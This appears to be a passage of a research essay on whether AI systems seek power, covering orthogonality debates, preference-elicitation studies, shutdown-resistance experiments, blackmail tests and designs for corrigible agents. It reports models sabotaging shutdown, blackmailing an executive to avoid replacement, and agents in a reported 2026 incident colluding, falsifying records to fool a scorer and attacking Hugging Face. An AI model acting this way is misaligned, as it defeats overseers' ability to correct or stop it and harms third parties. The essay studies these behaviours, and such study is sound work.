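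Wanting a means for its own sake can even be a handicap. A chess program that always protected its queen would lose games it could have won by sacrificing it. The best programs evaluate each move by whether it helps them win. Similarly, an agent that valued computers too much to risk any of them could lose to one that valued them only as a means of making paperclips.

The hoarder might still have a slight advantage. *instrumental goals equally tractable* considers an agent that needs 5 percent more computation to check its plans because its goal is complicated. It argues that the agent should do the extra computation, because a helper that didn't share its goal would be no use to it. That explains why the agent wouldn't build a hoarder, but not how it would keep up with one that somebody else had built.

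The size of the disadvantage therefore matters. Suppose equal numbers of hoarders and paperclip makers compete. If the hoarders multiply 5 percent faster per generation, they outnumber the paperclip makers ten to one after about 47 generations. If they multiply only 0.01 percent faster, it takes about 23,000. The smaller difference seems closer to the truth for a goal like paperclips, because a patient paperclip maker can put everything into growth and leave the paperclips until it has won. Until then, only the checks slow it down. An agent that had to keep people healthy along the way could not postpone its goal like this, so it would be at a greater disadvantage.

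Human evolution doesn't clearly support either side. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites mathematics, monasteries and space rockets as signs that simple animal urges grow into something richer when combined with intelligence. If so, an intelligent machine might also outgrow a simple goal such as making paperclips. But natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes without producing people who want this above everything else, as the invention of birth control shows. Selection for power might likewise produce machines that want many different things that led to power in the past.

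Competition may not favour greater intelligence either. A reader of the essay replied that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly could outcompete a few clever ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with people to rule the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is true of ants, but simple programs spreading over the internet might adapt much faster.

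#### If one system wins early

Selection also takes time, so a system with an arbitrary goal might first get far enough ahead to stop all its rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the main objection. The author answers that the winner would have to keep thinking, because repairing itself, watching for new threats and controlling its descendants would take a great deal of intelligence.

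But it could use that intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, just as a paperclip maker can use factories. It could also prevent further evolution by destroying any copy of itself that had changed, because selection requires differences between individuals. The better answer is that a single system may never get so far ahead. Hendrycks expects many advanced systems to develop gradually, because armies, companies and individuals will want different ones.

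#### If developers do the selecting

LeCun argues that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. His argument is still somewhat persuasive because, for now, people decide which AI systems to copy. They can choose ones that stop when asked, much as breeders choose dogs that don't bite.

Hendrycks replies that developers are under pressure as well. If a rival's agent makes more money, a company may loosen the constraints on its own. Customers can't always tell a useful agent from one that only seems useful, so both will sell. And once AI systems design their successors, people will have less say in what those successors are like. He accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

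Dog breeders can select against biting because they can see when a dog bites. If customers usually noticed when an agent took computing power without permission, its makers would lose business, and selection would work against that behaviour too. But if customers usually noticed only that the agent finished its work faster, they would unintentionally select for taking computing power without permission.

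The selection argument has the advantage that observations could count against it, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists several. One would be that increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals training gave them even as their understanding of the world changes a great deal. Another would be that systems able to modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without coming to care more about keeping their options open. A third would be that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

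### Between independence and convergence

The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent. Land thinks that as minds become more intelligent, their goals converge on intelligence itself. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* falls between these views. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explains, she thinks some of an agent's values depend on how it thinks and describes the world, so they change as its thinking improves. She therefore doesn't think an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it learns, and values, which stay the same. But she doesn't expect all minds to end up wanting the same thing.

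Omohundro describes a traveller whose three preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago form a circle, so it keeps paying to travel from one city to the next. A more intelligent traveller would notice the problem and could solve it by reversing any one of the preferences. Any of the three cities could become its favourite, depending on which preference it reversed. Its greater intelligence gives it a reason to change its preferences but doesn't determine which one it should change.

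Learning about the world can have the same effect. Suppose an agent wants to keep patients alive and then discovers how to freeze them so that doctors might revive them in a century. Its goal formed when every patient was clearly either alive or dead, so the goal may not determine whether a frozen patient counts as alive. Two equally intelligent agents could answer that question differently and therefore want different things.

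This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which minds are possible. Some of his allies make a stronger claim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry, presents the thesis as true in practice, not merely by definition. It acknowledges that the thesis would be in doubt if agents found it especially hard to work out how to keep pursuing any goal except being nice to all intelligent life. The frozen patients pose a more ordinary difficulty, because an agent with a kind goal would face it too.

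If Taylor is right, a system's present attitude to power is an uncertain guide to its attitude once it is much more capable. A system that cared only about patients might come to want power over hospitals because it had changed its mind about what care requires, and one that began by collecting computers might lose interest in them. Both changes are more likely on her view than under strict independence, but we can't tell from it which way a given system will change or how far.

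### Whether insight would bring respect for others

Some philosophers hope that minds will converge on morality as they become wiser. People have learned much about science and mathematics by reasoning, and perhaps they have learned about right and wrong the same way. Hendrycks discusses the philosopher Peter Singer's account of moral progress, in which people first cared about their families and tribes and gradually extended their concern to other nations and races. A superior mind might extend it to everyone.

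Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a rational being merely as a means. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of this. When I pursue a goal, I treat it as worth pursuing. But most goals matter only because someone has chosen them, so I must think that my capacity to choose gives them their worth, and I must therefore value that capacity. Other people have it too, so consistency requires me to value it in them. If the argument works, a rational machine that dominated people would be contradicting itself.

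Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume reject Korsgaard's argument. Hume thought reason tells us what is true and how to get what we want, but cannot by itself give us a desire. A machine could know everything about human suffering, reason without error and still not care. On this view, Korsgaard's argument fails for two reasons. A machine may pursue paperclips without thinking they are worth pursuing. And even if it values its own ability to choose, it need not value anyone else's, just as I can want my own car to start without caring about my neighbour's.

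Kantians can reply that wanting a car to start is just a preference, whereas thinking that something is *worth* doing involves a reason that others could share. This is a fair reply for a person who argues about what is worth doing and expects to be taken seriously, but it does little to protect people from a machine that never makes such claims. The machine could still be very good at planning, even if a Kantian might say it isn't fully rational.

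*Moral realists*, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, face a similar problem. Some argue that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If so, a machine with no motive to avoid killing doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong. But it could still predict with perfect accuracy which acts people would call wrong, and use that knowledge to deceive them.

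Hendrycks breaks the hope down into three premises, all of which must be true if intelligence alone is to make AI systems safe:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can discover which are true.
- The true ones would be good for people if AI systems acted on them.
- AI systems that knew them would act on them rather than on something else.

If we give each of the three premises a 70 percent chance of being true and treat them as independent, the chance that they all hold, and so provide safety, is only about 34 percent (0.7³ = 0.343). The premises may support one another, which would raise the figure, but Hendrycks is right that nobody should rely on all three.

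The second premise may be the least obvious. Utilitarians think we should maximise the total happiness of all beings that can feel. A powerful AI system that agreed might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines. A Kantian system would not lie to people or kill them, but it might do little to help them live well. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society as if we didn't know what position we would have in it. A system that followed this method would protect people if it counted them as members of society. But people who use the method rarely count cows as members, and a superior mind might leave us out in the same way.

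Even a mind that respected people could want a great deal of power to act, since more power would let it do more good. A Kantian system could accept reciprocal power, in which people kept as much control over it as it had over them. A utilitarian system might refuse this arrangement if it thought people would use their control to prevent the best outcome.

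## What present AI systems show

Researchers can ask current AI systems what they prefer and observe how the systems respond to a threat of shutdown or a chance to gain more resources. In tests, some systems have sabotaged a shutdown or blackmailed an executive, and in July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on a real company. These episodes look like attempts to gain or keep power, but a system can behave this way without valuing power for its own sake.

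An AI system that appears to seek power may be pursuing its task too hard, taking whatever the task requires and ignoring everything else. It may also be imitating the human writing it learned from, in which people fear death and fictional robots turn on their makers. A language model may continue such a story when its prompt resembles one. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What the system is doing | After it finishes its task | If people clearly tell it to give up the power | If the same choice comes up in another setting |
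|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing power for its own sake | It still tries to keep or gain power | It obeys only if it cares more about obeying | It makes the same choice |
| Pursuing a task too hard | It loses interest in power | It obeys if it treats the instruction as part of the task | Its choice depends on what the new task needs |
| Imitating human text | It does what the story suggests | It obeys if it is playing an obedient character | Its choice depends on the style and the plot |

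More than one explanation can be true at once, because training can turn a means into an end, as it did for Salib's key collector.

### What models say they want

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a wish for power in the preferences that language models state. They made 23 models choose, by answering A or B, between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model without a preference often picks the same letter every time.

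They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their formula, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 when the two averages are equal. If property rights for AIs have an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1). The model should then choose property rights about 84 percent of the time.

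The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The largest models hardly ever had circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller.

To measure how much models value power, the researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, with separate scores for coercive power, which relies on physical force, and non-coercive power. They then calculated how closely each score correlated with a model's utilities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's preference for outcomes rises in step with the power they give an AI, and −1 would mean that it falls as that power rises.

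The models' utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, and this correlation did not change as models became more capable. The correlation with coercive power fell as capability increased, and the larger models were strongly averse to it, although some capable models still favoured it.

Non-coercive power can include more than power to act. One of the 500 outcomes, "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google", would bring both a large budget and authority over many people. Another is becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Nearly everything people write about careers implies that the first is better, so a model could learn to prefer it by imitation, without wanting to run Google. A better test would hold the benefit fixed and vary only who receives it. If a model preferred that a thousand new processors go to itself rather than to a cancer laboratory, imitation would be a less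 natural explanation, since few people write that way about computers.

On AI systems' power over themselves, Mazeika and colleagues measured models' preferences about changes to their own values. If a model gave one outcome a utility of 2 and another 0.5, the researchers added a new outcome in which the model would come to prefer the second to the first. They scored the severity of this reversal as 1.5, the difference between the two utilities. More capable models more strongly dispreferred severe reversals. The argument for goal preservation predicts this, but a model with good values would give the same answers. A model that ranks a famine as much worse than a parking fine should disprefer a future in which it ranks them the other way. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values.

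They also tested whether models value things as means. In each of 20 small scenarios, some starting situations were more likely to end well than others, with a 70 percent chance, for example, rather than 20 percent. The more capable the model, the more closely its preferences among the starting situations matched their chances of ending well. The match broke down when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. This is some evidence for the first part of Omohundro's argument, that a capable system recognizes which things are useful for which ends, but it doesn't show how much the system would do to get those things.

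### Whether the preferences last and whether they motivate

A system that values power should value it in more than one setting. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities they measured stayed stable under translation, misspelling, rewording and long stretches of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task, having five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. They compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked directly.

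The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between settings (average rank correlation 0.96), but 61 percent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

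The list included outcomes directly related to power, such as an AI gaining 100,000 processors or stopping its own shutdown. Three of the five models ranked the outcomes about themselves in the same order in every setting, but those outcomes still moved by about two and a half places relative to the rest of the list. The dollar value a model placed on an AI gaining processors or internet access typically changed by a factor of 2.3 between settings.

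This counts against a fixed desire for power and fits imitation better, but it isn't decisive, because a ghostwriter might also choose differently for Reddit and for a school essay without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

A more demanding test is whether a model works harder when the reward is an outcome it ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked in either its top or its bottom third. A panel of other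 language models compared the entries without seeing which reward was on offer.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models could do better, since their entries won 77 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman told them how important it was to perform well. The models also did worse work when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, so the sponsor had some effect.

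The rewards in this experiment were lives saved in different groups and changes in government policy. The experiment didn't offer the models processors or protection from retraining, so it doesn't directly test whether they want power, though the same design could. It does show that a model can rank something highly and still not work harder to get it. If valuing power means consistently giving up other things for it, a high utility in Mazeika's experiment is not enough to show that a model values power, because the model doesn't have to give anything up to choose A over B.

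### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, explained in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) that models learn in training to get round obstacles, and that people had long predicted models would come to treat a shutdown as one. In its experiment, a model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen.

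The later paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with the shutdown. How often a model did so depended on how clearly the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Models also obeyed less often when this instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

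Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, reran the experiment with slight changes. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 attempts under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions did not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions said to allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
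| The instructions said that allowing a shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learned that someone would wipe it and install a newer one | 100% |
| The shutdown came after the model had finished its task | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance, because the team counted a response as a failure to comply unless the model immediately asked for the next problem. In many of the failures, the model tried to save work or hand in the answers early. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 attempts each.

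The last condition in the table is the best evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, because such a desire wouldn't disappear when the maths was finished. The models behaved more like Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it delivers the coffee. If a system aims to follow instructions, a clear instruction also gives it more reason not to resist.

However, the models may not have believed in the shutdown. In 89 percent of the attempts where Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who hears a voice say that taking the key will end the game. A perfect record in 1,000 attempts is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence),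 or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and the DeepMind team found the same when it tried Palisade's wording. The team accepts that a mild preference for survival could exist and that this experiment is too noisy to measure it.

In the discussion of the post, the researcher distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself across tasks. He thought the experiment gave evidence only of the narrow kind. A reader replied that the narrow kind was the dangerous one, because a system that concludes in every session that staying on would help will resist in every session, even without a lasting desire to do so. The researcher agreed that this was possible but thought the difference mattered for how people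 could respond. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, people can put obedience first in those instructions, which is harder to do with a goal the model brings with it.

### Blackmail without an assigned goal

Another reader, commenting on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, raised a case that the conflict between task and shutdown doesn't explain. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company that was about to replace them, and let them discover evidence of an executive's affair. In some versions, the company's plans also conflicted with a goal the researchers had assigned to the model. According to the passage the reader quoted, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and faced only the threat of replacement.

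The company told the models that the replacement had exactly the same goals and would perform better. An agent that valued survival only as a means should have welcomed the replacement, just as the antibiotic agent should welcome a better researcher with the same goal. Blackmail in this version is therefore stronger evidence of a desire to survive than anything in the maths experiment.

The models' reasoning varied. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that replacing them must be a mistake because they had served the company well, or expressed doubt that the new model really had the same goals. Some invented rules that permitted them to protect themselves. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

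It is also a serious possibility that the models were imitating fiction, since blackmail is the obvious next step in a story with an adulterous executive, a secret in the files and a deadline. Researchers could test this by changing who is under threat. A model motivated by self-preservation would have little reason to blackmail someone to save an unrelated system in another department, but a model continuing a thriller might do so as readily as it would to save itself. Researchers could also replace the affair with something less dramatic, such as a chance for the model to delay its own replacement by leaving a form unsent. If models regularly left the form unsent when their own replacement was at stake and sent it otherwise, that would be hard to explain as imitation of a familiar plot.

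### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents exceeding their authorised scope happened outside any fictional scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what the agents were trying to do.

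Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended because the test was faulty. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but expected an automatic scorer to check their methods and disqualify them. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up the check they expected. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

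The agents wanted the power to act, and they got a good deal of it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Others hoped to find solutions to their tasks, or to obtain login details and computing infrastructure that the group could share and use in its project. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing there that would affect the scoring. If it valued access for its own sake, it should have wanted to keep the access it had. However, the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may also have run out of time.

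Several agents gave up power over themselves by volunteering for experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, so that the others would learn something. A drive to survive would produce the opposite behavior, but the sacrifice was often small because recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, or that had already seen an answer and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Volunteers with a good chance of passing would be better evidence that agents cared more about the group, or about the shared goal, than about their own continuation.

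Some agents also gained power over other agents. One coordinator directed hundreds of them and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. By Dahl's measure, this was power if the agents would otherwise have done something else, as many presumably would have. But the coordinator wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate rather than own everything, and it used its position to divide up the work. It resembled Allen's basketball coach more than a tyrant, although the agents it directed were breaking into somebody's property.

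The agents showed little interest in controlling people. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed to want to deceive humans, even while falsifying records to mislead the scorer. They harmed Hugging Face the way the antibiotic agent harms patients when it takes over a hospital's computers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but carried it out anyway because it might help. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

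Excessive persistence at a task explains most of this behavior. OpenAI itself described the main model involved as "highly-persistent". Imitation could explain why the agents were excited to find one another and ready to help their "peers", but it does not explain well why they spent several days on technical work on a scoring system. A lasting desire for power would explain why they wanted access but not why they cared so much about test scores.

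The investigators' evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read this reasoning and made little effort to disguise it, which makes it better evidence than it might have been. But METR had only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records, and could not run new tests on the main model. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information from the report. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, criticised these terms as extremely restrictive. One agent had refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, and another reader asked for its name so that people could honour it.

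The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Both answers would help to distinguish between the possible explanations for it. Investigators could also rerun the test with solvable tasks, or tell the agents truthfully that nothing checks their methods. Agents that were only seeking a high score would then have no reason to attack anyone. If some still collected login details that were useless for the test, that would suggest they had come to want access for its own sake.

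### How far this carries over to minds beyond human ability

The trends in Mazeika's results can't safely be extended to superhuman systems. More capable models were more averse to coercive power and to changes in their values. If both trends continued, a superhuman model should hardly want coercive power, but people would find it hard to correct. However, capability was measured with an exam that people wrote about things people know. Scores stop at 100 percent, and the exam can't measure how far a mind exceeds people. Developers also train their systems to reject violence, and more capable systems may simply be better at learning which answer their developers want.

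It isn't clear that preferences become more fixed as capability rises. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better. But Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices the most between settings, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed them the least. A superhuman system could have preferences that are very consistent within each job but differ from one job to the next.

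A more basic limitation of the shutdown experiments is that a model could gain only the chance to finish some easy maths problems by sabotaging the shutdown. In Carlsmith's comparison between going rogue and cooperating, successful sabotage was worth very little, so a weak disposition to obey was enough to prevent it. The experiments can't show whether the same disposition would hold if a system could gain control of a national power grid and expected to keep it. A more capable system would also be better at recognising a test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already suspicious of the shutdown test.

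The tendency to treat an obstacle to a task as something to remove seems the most likely to carry over to superhuman systems. It requires no special desire, and better planning makes it more effective. METR thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached some goals together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. A superhuman system might be able to reach such goals by itself.

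The participants in the DeepMind discussion disagreed about whether instructions would keep this tendency in check. The reader who worried about narrow convergence expected it to grow stronger as developers train systems on longer tasks, since a system that ignored useful intermediate goals would perform badly at those tasks. The researcher expected more capable systems to understand instructions better, which would make it easier to limit them in ordinary language. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports the reader's view, because those agents understood that the attack was outside their assignment but lacked a strong enough reason to stay within it.

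Researchers could track this by giving each new generation of models the same task and recording how strong an instruction it takes to stop them from removing the obstacle. They would have to raise the stakes as the models became more capable, so that the models always had something to gain by resisting. If each generation needed a stronger instruction than the last, that would warn developers before they built a system that no instruction could stop.

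## Designing agents with little reason to seek power

If an agent wants power only as a means, its designers can remove that desire by changing its goal, making power harder or riskier to gain, or enabling it to achieve more with the power it has. If the antibiotic agent already had all the computers it could use, it would have no reason to take over a hospital's. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would still want the hospital's computers. It might hold back because failure could mean losing the power it already had, but only different training would remove the desire.

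Carlsmith calls these two approaches *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, and *option control*, which shapes the choices it faces. He thinks writers on alignment focus too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or defences that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies combine the two approaches to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. In Carlsmith's example of the employee who could rob her company, better security might cut her chance of getting away with it from 50 to 30 percent. Stealing would then be worth 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 to her, so she would stay honest even in the job she hates, which she values at 30.

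### Goals with limits

Designers could give an agent a narrowly scoped goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the example of having fun tonight. Goldstein and Robinson describe an extreme case, in which an AI wants only to shut down.

Making an agent impatient has a similar effect. For the agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a 10 percent chance of shutdown each time, removing that risk was worth about 4.7 when γ was 0.9. When γ is 0.5, the agent's future is worth 2 without the risk and about 1.8 with it, so it would give up only about 0.2 to remove the risk.

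The same impatience makes the agent less useful. Suppose growing a bacterial culture reduces the agent's reward by 1 now and yields a result worth 5 three steps later. With γ at 0.9, the result is worth about 3.6 now, so the agent grows the culture. With γ at 0.5, it is worth only about 0.6, so the agent doesn't grow it.

A company that wants an agent to run a research programme for five years will therefore prefer a patient one, and if it doesn't build one, a rival may. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals. Carlsmith is less sure. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over unlimited periods, and he thinks people could get much useful work from systems that care only about the short term. But five years might be long enough for a capable agent to gain power and use it. An agent could also acquire a broader goal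 than its designers intended. For example, an agent trained to be harmless might come to want to minimise all harm, including harm in the distant future.

Some researchers hope that trained systems will have a bundle of habits, each applying in particular situations, rather than a single overall goal. An agent like this might collect computers when a task required them and then stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt this would be enough. Planning is so useful that highly capable systems will probably learn to do it, and a system that plans can notice that power would help. Even if a system doesn't plan, training keeps the habits that lead to success, and some of those could be habits of gaining power.

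### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Instead of limiting the goal, designers could penalise the agent for becoming more powerful. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent gets a reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In a simplified form, its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

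R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at another goal, *i*, after taking action *a*, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could do at that goal after doing nothing. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the antibiotic agent's other goals are sorting files and predicting the weather, and it could currently score 10 on each. Testing molecules on its own computers earns 5 and leaves both scores unchanged. Taking over the hospital's computers earns 8 but raises the scores to 16 and 14, an average change of 5. If λ is 1, the takeover is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so the agent uses its own computers. If λ is 0.5, the takeover is worth 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, so the agent goes ahead. The penalty prevents the takeover only if λ is above 0.6.

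The method also discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. If the staff are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so both scores would be 0. Disabling the switch would keep them at 10, and the method would penalize the agent for the difference.

Because the formula counts losses as well as gains, it also penalises accidental damage, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment and so reducing what it could do later. Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in SafeLife, a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents caused fewer side effects and still did their tasks well. In the grid worlds, the method worked even when he generated the other goals at random.

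The method can fail in several ways. If λ is too low, the penalty changes nothing, and if λ is too high, the agent won't do anything important, since important work usually changes what is possible. The penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, so the agent could ruin a distant farm without penalty if the farm made no difference to its file-sorting. It could also build a helper that gathered computers for antibiotic research but refused to sort files or predict the weather. The agent's scores on those goals would stay the same while its project gained power. Turner does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

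He also explains why an agent might want to limit its side effects even without a penalty for them. If it doesn't yet know its real goal but expects people to tell it later, it has a reason to keep its options open until they do.

### Deferring because it might be wrong

An agent that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

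Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good, they will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch working because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks. Lightning would disable the robot whether or not the action was good, so the robot would still have reason to guard against it.

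Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that they allow an action of that value. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. When the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

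Real people make mistakes, and the robot may become more confident. The table shows what each option is worth if the stakes remain +10 and −10.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the robot is 95 percent sure, it does better to ignore a person who errs one time in ten. With these stakes, it defers only if the person's chance of making a mistake is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If it is certain that the action is good, it defers only to someone who never errs. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a superhuman mind might come to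 judge all of us to be as unreliable as toddlers, and it might be wrong about what we want.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot permanently unsure about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies does less good for people, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself whether to go ahead.

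Whether an AI defers to a person also depends on what each of them knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases in which both have private information, and finds that giving either of them more can make the AI defer more or less. For example, if a robot can see that a culture is contaminated and the staff can't, it learns nothing about the contamination from their approval, so it has less reason to ask them.

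Thorstad thinks uncertainty could still make AI systems much more willing to accept shutdown, because an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong. If such a request cut the robot's confidence from 0.95 to 0.3, acting would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the robot would stop. This seems right about an agent that cares what people want, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that their robot does. A machine that wanted only paperclips would learn from the same request that people were about to interfere.

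### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting. Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for it in 2015, which Thorstad restates. A corrigible agent

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
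- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

An agent could meet only some of these conditions. The indifferent agent that Soares and colleagues proposed has no reason to resist when people press its shutdown button, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

Thornley works on the narrower *shutdown problem* of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its off button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorem about the agent that tampers with its button applies to agents that have a preference between carrying on and shutting down. Two further theorems suggest that useful agents will nearly always have such a preference.

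One of them is about agents that can tell better results from worse. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In at least 30, it prefers one run and so has a reason to influence the button.

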